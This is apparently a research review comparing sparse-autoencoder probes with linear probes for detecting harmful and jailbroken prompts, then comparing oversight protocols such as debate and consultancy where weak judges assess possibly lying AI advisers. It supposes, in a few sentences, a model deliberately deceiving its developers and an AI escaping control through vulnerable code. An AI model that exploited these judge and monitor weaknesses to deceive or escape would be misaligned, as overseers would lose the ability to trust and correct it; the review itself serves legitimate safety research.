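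A linear probe starts from a concept that someone has already chosen. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, label them, and fit one weight to each activation. The probe's score for a new text is

w · x + b,

which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A probe that uses all the activations is called dense. Researchers can also train a probe on an autoencoder's features instead, usually on only a few of them, which makes it a sparse probe.

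Researchers often measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the concept it is meant to detect than to a randomly chosen text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

### DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained a jailbreak, because it mattered to people outside interpretability and might suit sparse autoencoders. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to avoid this problem and generalize better to new kinds of prompt.

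They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the probes on a shifted set of 3,850 prompts, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. Both the training set and the shifted set also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the similar prompts and above 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on the similar prompts, but it did worse than the dense probe on the shifted ones, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

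It is less clear how much worse the sparse probes were. The post's summary calls their performance on the shifted set "distinctly worse", but in its detailed results the gap was generally small for probes with five or more features. Someone who reads only the summary may think the gap was larger than the team measured.

The team had originally trained the autoencoders on ordinary text, not on the model's replies in conversation, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The team tried several fine-tuning methods, and all worked about equally well.

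To test whether the autoencoders had lost information that the probes needed, the team also trained a dense probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. It scored less than 0.003 below the original dense probe on similar prompts, but 0.048 below it on the shifted set, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoders. On the shifted set, the original probe would rank a harmful prompt below a harmless one less than once in 1,000 comparisons, while the probe on the rebuilt activations would do so about once in 20. Limiting the probe to a few features cannot explain this loss, because this probe had no such limit.

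The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them. But it kept autoencoders as a tool for jobs such as debugging, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems.

### Marks and Nanda

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, discussed the result publicly with Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors. Marks was glad that the team had run the experiments but thought they did not test the main claims for sparse autoencoders, which were that the autoencoders represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make sparse probes better at handling new kinds of prompt. He thought the team had tested a broader hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.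 He had never seen a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

Marks also thought the team's conclusion was too narrow. In his view, if an obvious method that involves no interpretability beats an autoencoder, this is almost always a reason to think that interpretability as a whole is less useful. He counted a linear probe as such a method if researchers use it only to classify texts and ignore the direction it finds in the activations.

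Nanda replied that a complete, crisp set of concepts should have done better. People care about detecting harmful intent, so in his words, "if linear probes work and SAEs don't, that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have been satisfied if autoencoders had come a close second. He took the gap as a sign that the autoencoders had not found the right concept, either because the model lacks it or because the autoencoders were poor. He stressed that this was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Other attempts to use autoencoders had failed, researchers kept finding defects in them, and the few successes seemed contrived or concerned only discovery. His team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

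A company that wants to detect harmful prompts should follow Nanda and use the linear probe, regardless of why the autoencoders did worse. The reason matters more to a funder. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post imagines that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", which nearly matches what people mean by harmful intent. An autoencoder that found this concept would describe the model correctly but detect harmful intent less accurately than a probe trained on people's labels.

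However, Marks's objection does not explain the result for the rebuilt activations. An autoencoder that left nothing out would rebuild the activations exactly, and a probe would do equally well on the original and rebuilt versions. The lower score on the shifted set is direct evidence that these autoencoders were incomplete, whether or not harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts.

### Four places to put the blame

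Nanda and Marks were partly disagreeing about what had failed. There are at least four candidates, and each suggests a different next step.

| What is to blame | What this would mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | The concepts people need are not made up of a few features inside the model | Test the idea on systems whose features are known |
| This implementation | The features exist, but these autoencoders missed them | Improve the autoencoders and repeat the test |
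| The task | Autoencoders suit other tasks better | Choose other tasks in advance and test those |
| The whole family | Interpretability adds little for jobs like this | Compare other interpretability methods with ordinary baselines |

Smith and colleagues considered three explanations for the negative result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of basic concepts, or it might be one that their autoencoders had learned badly. The autoencoders might also have represented accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real ones, so that training a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. They could not tell which explanation was responsible and guessed that it was a mixture.

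With artificial data, researchers can test a technique's implementation in a setting where the idea behind it is known to hold. Korznikov and colleagues built activations out of 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, so the idea behind sparse autoencoders was true by construction. They trained four autoencoder designs on the data. When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%.

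These failures cannot come from a flaw in the idea. They show that an autoencoder can rebuild the activations fairly well and still miss most of the features in them. DeepMind's autoencoders used the JumpReLU design, one of the three that did badly. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model. But the results from one set of autoencoders are far too little evidence for a funder to give up on the whole idea.

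DeepMind's gains from fine-tuning also suggest a problem with the implementation. So does *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026), which starts from a proof that two autoencoders can have the same reconstruction error and sparsity but preserve different information. A probe for one concept may work better on the first autoencoder's output, while a probe for another concept works better on the second's. Deshpande added a training penalty for changes in what linear probes would predict. On GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, this reduced the changes by about 11% with no increase in reconstruction error. But in a single test on another model, it did not improve probes limited to a few features, so it is only a partial answer to DeepMind's result.

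Some evidence also suggests that better designs will not be enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers had made autoencoders better at rebuilding activations over that period. The newer designs also seemed slightly better for probing, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

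### More tasks and stronger baselines

DeepMind tested one concept, harmful intent, while Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. If harmful intent was an unlucky choice, autoencoders should have done better on many of those tasks.

The study measured what autoencoders add to the methods practitioners already have. For each of 113 tasks, the team chose whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes among the options. This time an autoencoder probe did best on the validation data for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Some of those 14 probes had evidently done better on the validation data by luck.

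The team had expected this when training data was plentiful, so they made the tasks harder. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half the examples. They also changed the test data in eight tasks, for instance by translating it. Autoencoders gave no advantage on average in any of these conditions.

In one task, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's label fit the examples that researchers had used to choose it, but the label was too broad.

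The choice of baseline changed the results a good deal. Most of the probes used only the activations for the last word or part of a word in each prompt. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that autoencoders had a small advantage when probes used the whole prompt, so the team tried whole-prompt probes on 60 of the tasks.

| Autoencoder probe uses | Baseline uses | Autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
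| End of the prompt | End of the prompt | 2.2% |
| Whole prompt | End of the prompt | 19.6% |
| Whichever does better in validation | Whichever does better in validation | 8.7% |

The middle row makes autoencoders look much more promising, but much of the gain comes from letting only the autoencoder method read the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, who led the study, write that they repeatedly found an encouraging result for autoencoders, looked harder for a good baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. Some early wins on noisy data vanished when they stopped using the test scores to choose the best method.

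Researchers can also err in the other direction, by improving the baseline and neglecting the technique. Kantamneni and colleagues say that further work on autoencoder probes might reverse their result. They mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which modified autoencoder probes outperformed baselines on safety-related data, but those baselines all used a single position in the prompt. This looks like another example of the middle row of the table, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against explaining the whole disagreement this way in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. To find the cause, someone would have to repeat both studies with the same model, data, features and classifier.

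The choice of layer may also have favoured the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post pointed out that some concepts may be easier to find in other layers. A dense probe can combine many loosely related activations, but a sparse probe needs a few features that closely match the concept. Someone replied that this was a fair point but doubted it would make much difference.

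Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar problem in a test of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour. The goal was to make a model answer in a chosen language. A method that worked directly on the activations scored 84.5, and a version that used an autoencoder scored 42.3. These scores are a good reason to choose the direct method as tested, but they came from different layers, so they do not show how much of the gap was due to the autoencoder.

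### Random baselines

A baseline can also check whether a good score means anything. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random autoencoders that nearly matched fully trained ones for interpretability, and the two performed similarly in other tests. Probes on a single feature were right 69% of the time with the partly random autoencoders and 72% with the trained ones. On editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. In that test, researchers might try to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

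Some of these autoencoders were only partly random. In the version that came closest to full training, each feature's direction started at a random value and could turn by up to about 37 degrees. Because the activations contain thousands of numbers, this leaves a lot of room to learn. The versions with fixed random parts are better controls, and several of their scores were clearly lower. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variation in the activations, while the fixed versions explained 58% and 60%. Fixing the decoder also cut the score for editing facts from above 0.7 to about 0.6.

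Probing performance barely dropped even then. In one setting, an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder and a trained one both scored 70%. Korznikov and colleagues think this happens because an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will have some that match almost any concept by chance.

These results weaken the evidence for sparse autoencoders but do not add another failed application to Nanda's list. The team presents its work as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

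### A defect that researchers could repair

Some models produce a few enormous activations, which can make one direction account for nearly all the variation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this distorts the usual ways of evaluating an autoencoder. Suppose one direction accounts for 99% of the variation, and an autoencoder reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of the rest. It misses only 0.3% of the total, so its reported score is 99.7%. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

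The large activations also made the features that seemed most important the least reliable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. For GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 features had no match in the new autoencoder, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Several features can combine in many ways to form one huge direction, and each training run produced a different combination.

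Delisle and Tan's simple repair was to remove the main direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The repair also helped with the practical task of using the top features to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% on one model, but only to 7.1% and 2.0% on two others.

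So some poor results are partly due to the implementation, which researchers can improve. Anyone who had tried this grammar task before the repair might have concluded that autoencoders were useless for it.

However, the repair does not overturn DeepMind's negative result on autoencoders. The defect barely affected Gemma 2 9B, where 92% of the top features had a match before the repair and 94.5% had one afterwards. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, the public set from which DeepMind's came, the error outside the main direction was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the reported error. When Delisle and Tan tested probes that used 20 features on four tasks, the repair changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. Even after the repair, about a third to a half of all features had no match in another training run, so at least one other defect remains.

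### Adding up weak results

Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, but that the shortage of good results worried them. Several weak results can together provide strong evidence if they do not share the same fault.

Suppose a developer thinks that the odds are 3 to 1 that sparse autoencoders are worth developing. After a negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the odds fall to 2.1 to 1, and the probability from 75% to 68%. If five such results are independent, their ratios multiply:

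0.7^5 ≈ 0.17.

The odds then fall to about 1 to 2, a probability of 34%. None of the five alone would have persuaded the developer to abandon the technique, but together they make abandoning it look sensible.

Now suppose that all five tests used the same set of autoencoders. If the technique is not worth developing, each test has a 90% chance of failing. If it is worth developing, there is still an even chance that this set is defective. A defective set also fails each test 90% of the time, and a sound one fails 36% of the time. A single failure has the same ratio as before, because the average of 90% and 36% is 63%, and 0.63 / 0.9 is 0.7. But the ratio for five failures is

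(0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.36^5) / 0.9^5 ≈ 0.51.

The probability that the technique is worth developing falls to 60% instead of 34%. More tests of the same autoencoders could never bring the ratio below 0.5, since a defective set would explain any number of failures. A sixth failure would multiply the odds by only 0.99, so the test is hardly worth running. A failure with an unrelated set of autoencoders would multiply them by 0.7.

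The real results lie between these two cases. DeepMind's test and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues used versions of the same model, looked at the same layer number and took their autoencoders from Gemma Scope. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. A third negative result, about making a model forget dangerous biological knowledge, shares an author with DeepMind's post. Counting these as three independent failures would exaggerate the case against autoencoders.

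Other results are more independent. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders from a different team, and reached the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues report that a separate team led by Wu tested 500 concepts on another Gemma model. Four baselines beat the autoencoder at detecting the concepts, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat it at steering the model towards them. These results should change the developer's view more than another test on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope would.

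The calculation should also include positive results. The small win that Anthropic researchers reported in detecting biology-related misuse has a ratio above 1. The ratio should not be far above 1, because the win came from a single dataset and the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a stronger baseline might have reduced it.

### The case for discovery

The developer also has to decide what the technique is for. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance and uses the tool to detect, strengthen or remove it, while the positive results come from tasks in which researchers want to discover the concepts. In their view, sparse autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but a very good one for discovering unknown ones.

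There is a plausible explanation for these defeats. An imperfect reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe that works on the originals has an advantage. Language models also learn to follow instructions, which makes prompting a strong rival to steering. But a linear probe cannot list concepts that nobody has thought of.

Nanda says the early hopes for autoencoders included finding unknown problems, representing concepts crisply and breaking activations down completely, which suggests that the discovery defence was not made up after the defeats. He said that his team had tested the other claims and that discovery still looked promising. The defence therefore keeps one of the original claims and gives up some of the others. Peng and colleagues still see some use for autoencoders on known concepts, and they point to some recent successes there.

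One of the defence's examples is a study that used autoencoders to generate hypotheses. Researchers trained them on news headlines and speeches in Congress, then looked for features that predicted which headlines people clicked on or which party a speaker belonged to. In another example, Anthropic researchers looked at which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers or has just finished the first line of a poem. These studies show that autoencoders can suggest ideas worth checking. Rajiv Movva, who helped lead the defence, also led the work on headlines and speeches, so confirmation from people with less at stake would be useful.

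Some evidence that autoencoders are useful comes from researchers who were otherwise disappointed by them. While preparing its data, DeepMind's team noticed that one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well from the punctuation alone. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the test. This made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used them to help clean the data on which the linear probe then outperformed them.

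Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often didn't match the labels in a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When the team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. Using another feature, the team found that the AI texts in a collection of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop.

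In both cases the team later found that an ordinary probe could have led them to the same discovery. For example, they ran the probe for AI writing over millions of words of other text, looked at what scored highest, and found punctuation. Subhash and Josh say that finding the fault was considerably easier with the autoencoder. They also doubt that a probe would work when the accidental pattern is only the second or third strongest signal in the data, because a single probe mixes all the signals into one score, whereas an autoencoder lists them separately. This may be the best reason to expect autoencoders to outperform probes at discovery, but nobody in the study tested it.

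Discovery tasks have their own baselines, which have already done better than expected. Marks mentions a model-auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for an autoencoder. He and his colleagues had also used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. He thinks results like these should lower people's opinion of the autoencoder's earlier successes, and often of interpretability as well.

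A list of interesting discoveries therefore does not show whether autoencoders are the best tool for making them. Subhash and Josh suggest a benchmark that would require a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Researchers could, for example, hide ten faults in a set of datasets and give two groups the same number of hours to find them, one with an autoencoder and the other with probes, search and a language model. If, after checking for false alarms, the first group had found seven faults and the second four, autoencoders would have outperformed their rivals at a task their supporters recommend them for. The comparison should also include the resources needed to train the autoencoder, unless the researchers can use one that is already public.

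## Comparing oversight methods: debate and its alternatives

Baselines matter even more in tests of oversight protocols than in tests of interpretability methods, because researchers can decide how good the baseline is. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers often choose how frequently that answer is wrong, and the more often it is, the better debate looks by comparison.

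### Four methods and how each can fail

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers to a question. The methods differ in the help the judge gets.

| Method | What the judge gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question | The judge doesn't know enough to answer it |
| Consultancy | One consultant's case for one answer | The judge believes a wrong consultant or rejects a right one |
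| Double consultancy | Two consultants' separate cases for different answers | The judge finds the wrong case more convincing |
| Debate | Two cases, and each debater's replies to the other | The debater with the wrong answer wins in spite of the replies |

Comparing debate with double consultancy shows whether the debaters' replies to each other help the judge, and comparing double consultancy with consultancy shows whether hearing a second side helps. Any of these methods can also leave the judge less accurate than when working alone.

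Supporters of debate expect it to work because they think lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test this, researchers need a debater who can refute the lie and a judge who can follow the refutation.

### How often the consultant is right

Let q be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and b the probability that the judge rejects it when it is wrong. If there are only two answers, a judge who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one, so

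judge accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, which describes a rather trusting judge. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the consultant is right 80% of the time, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Now suppose that the same judge is right 70% of the time after a debate. Debate beats consultancy by 10 points in one experiment and loses by 8 in the other, although the judge is equally gullible in both. (A real judge who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably trust it more, which would raise a and lower b.)

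An even simpler baseline is to believe everything the consultant says, which gives an accuracy of q. The judge in this example beats this baseline when q is 0.5 but falls below it when q is 0.8. In the second case, out of 100 questions, the judge catches 6 of the consultant's 20 wrong answers but rejects 8 of its 80 right ones. Blind trust becomes harder to beat as AI systems improve. If a consultant is right 95% of the time, a judge who rejects only 2% of its right answers has to catch 38% of its wrong ones to match blind trust.

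But blind trust is useless as oversight because it never catches an error or a lie, so a developer needs to know b as well as the overall accuracy.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A 2023 study by Michael and colleagues had more encouraging results. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), that study introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Its judges, who could not see the passage the questions were about, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Many of their mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

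Khan and colleagues (2024) also found an advantage for debate, but it shrank when the judge could read the passage. Some of the benefit evidently came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants in Khan's study made judges less accurate. Judges agreed with these consultants more often, and half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer.

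In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy again, but they warned that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because the consultant had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and open debate, in which one debater chooses and the other has to oppose it. Judges followed the chosen answer less often in open debate than in open consultancy, and did slightly worse when it was right and better when it was wrong. In the formula, open debate lowered a and raised b, so whether it improved accuracy depended on how often the model was right. Recchia and colleagues note that open debate had no consistent advantage overall.

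### Debating claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, arguing for three rounds with access to reference sources. Each judge gave an answer before and after the arguments.

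Across 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% before they heard any arguments to 70.1% afterward, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultant argued for the right answer in 49% of sessions. The detailed results imply that judges reached the right answer in about 84% of those sessions, and in about 37% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. If these two rates stayed the same, judges would be right more often with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. If the consultant was right 80% of the time, judges using consultancy would be right about 75% of the time.

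The result is evidence that debate beats an adviser who is wrong half the time, but much weaker evidence that it would beat an ordinary chatbot, which chooses its own answers and is often right. The 50% figure is reasonable for some questions, though. For example, a company worried that a model is deliberately deceiving it cannot assume that the model usually argues for the truth.

Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). This does not show that debate fails with sceptics, because the 95% confidence interval for them runs from roughly 4 points worse to 14 points better, even if every session counts as independent. The team also tested directly whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.13).

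Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy, the baseline, raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points but lowered the mainstream group's by 7.5. In the mainstream group, 23% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Debate therefore had a much larger advantage over consultancy in the mainstream group, even though it helped both groups about equally.

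### Judges who expect the adviser to be right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A judge who believes an AI system is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues studied this by telling people, accurately, that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave an initial answer, then discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023. The team chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in double consultancy.

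Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they could have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time, so the gain does not look like a success for human oversight. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

These figures are close to what the COVID-19 study's results imply. The participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong, so b is about 0.38. With an overall accuracy of 71%, a is then about 0.82.

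| | COVID-19 claims | Law, medicine and Lojban |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right (q) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Judge right when adviser is right (a) | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Judge right when adviser is wrong (b) | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 71% |

The two groups of people were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Almost all of the 11-point difference in accuracy comes from differences in how often the adviser was right. The close match is partly luck, since the studies used different questions and procedures, but it shows that comparing the two accuracy figures directly would be misleading.

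Even 38% (72 of 192 cases) overstates how many errors the participants detected. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could just agree with it. The team found 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Asking questions until a model contradicts itself may not work on a more consistent model.

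Reading arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. The team had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues saw in open debate. Showing both sides may be worthwhile for a company that mainly wants to catch errors, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

The second study gave people far more time, with about 20 minutes per question for online research. The team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

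### The agent score difference

A protocol can score well on judge accuracy just because the model being tested is honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose the right answer to the questions in these experiments, so OpenTrust would beat every protocol that relies on a weak judge, but it would do nothing to stop a dishonest model from deceiving the judge.

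The team also objected to random consultancy. If the consultant argues for the wrong side half the time, debate's better results show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. This is worth knowing, but it does not help anyone find the best protocol.

They proposed measuring how much better an AI adviser does by telling the truth than by lying. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the adviser's answer when the adviser argues for the true one, and p(false) the probability that the judge gives to it when the adviser argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

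ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

If a judge gives a truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying adviser's answer a probability of 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The trusting judge described earlier would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of about 0.25. The score is the same whether the consultant is right on 50% of questions or 80%, because q does not appear in the formula. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge believes truth and lies equally.

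The team's experiment used a version of the score that avoids infinite values. By their formula, it equals 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so it can be at most 2. They tested 100 school-level maths questions with one judge, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, and let some of the advisers use a calculator. The last column below converts each score into the average probability the judge would assign to the right answer if the adviser argued for it half the time. This is 0.5 plus a quarter of the score.

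| Method | Agent score difference | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 | 81% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

Debate scored highest, at least 25 points above consultancy but only about 3 to 5 points above the judge working alone. Talking to the consultant made this judge much worse, so earlier experiments that compared debate only with consultancy could have made debate look far more helpful than it was.

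In this version, the new measure ranks the protocols in the same order as the old method, which made the consultant right half the time and averaged the judge's probabilities. Consultancy scores badly under both because the judge believed lying consultants almost as readily as truthful ones. The new measure's main advantages are that researchers no longer have to choose q and that it scores OpenTrust correctly.

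The logarithmic version can produce a different order. A judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and another with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 both have a difference of 0.2, but their logarithmic scores are 0.25 and 0.51. Researchers should therefore decide which version to use before they see the results.

Both versions average over questions, which can hide a few cases where lying is heavily rewarded. The team suggests also looking at the worst cases, because a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for an AI system to escape its developers' control. All the scores also rest on the assumption that a model told to argue for a false answer behaves like one that deceives without being told to.

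### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with a baseline, open consultancy, without making any participant defend an answer it thought was wrong. In both, a proposer model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In debate, a critic then decided whether to agree, while open consultancy had no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct.

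The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all of which a program could mark. The team measured judges by macro-F1, which is the average of a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying incorrect ones. They chose it over plain accuracy because a judge who approves everything can have high accuracy. The strongest model on the programming tasks solved 74% of them by itself, so a judge who approved all its solutions would be right about 74% of the time but would get a macro-F1 of only about 0.42 out of 1.

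The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with open consultancy. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what the advisers said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
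| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The range for Qwen3.5-122B comes from two sets of instructions to the judge. Simpler instructions improved the judge's performance in consultancy and halved debate's advantage, so a null result or a large gain may partly reflect the quality of the baseline's instructions.

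The team found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic. Because both conditions were missing from the same pairs, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Giving the gpt-oss judge a much better critic would help separate their effects. If the judge still gained nothing, its failure to check would be the likely cause.

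The team acknowledges that, with only five pairs, the explanation could fit by coincidence. But it is specific enough that a developer can test it before deciding to use debate, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

### Resolving disagreements

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, compared debate with a more cooperative method. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer throughout. In the cooperative method, two models that had given different answers looked for the source of their disagreement, considered each other's evidence, and either kept their answer or adopted the other's. After up to five rounds, the judge read the discussion and gave a final answer.

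The researchers used difficult questions from three collections, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two advisers was right. Combining the three collections with two pairs of advisers and two weak judges gave 12 conditions. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of them, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. These are the average accuracies.

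| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger adviser | 64.6% |

Judges seem to have done much better with debate than alone, apparently because the debates gave them two good candidates to choose from. One of the two advisers was always right, so a judge who picked by coin toss would have scored 50%, and on average the debates don't appear to have helped these judges choose any better than that.

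Double consultancy is the more revealing baseline because it used the same advisers and judges but let neither adviser see the other's arguments. The researchers mention one exception to the success of interactive methods. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, double consultancy scored 57% to 58% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, while disagreement resolution scored 38% to 39%. In their figures, double consultancy also beat debate in 8 of the 12 conditions, although the researchers write that the interactive methods generally did better. Double consultancy's better results than debate make the failure an anomaly for debate in Laudan's terms.

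A simpler alternative to disagreement resolution, always following the stronger adviser, would have been slightly more accurate on average. A developer could identify the stronger adviser by testing both on questions with known answers. However, disagreement resolution beat the stronger adviser in 5 of the 12 conditions, by up to 12 points, so the discussion sometimes produced better answers than either model had given alone.

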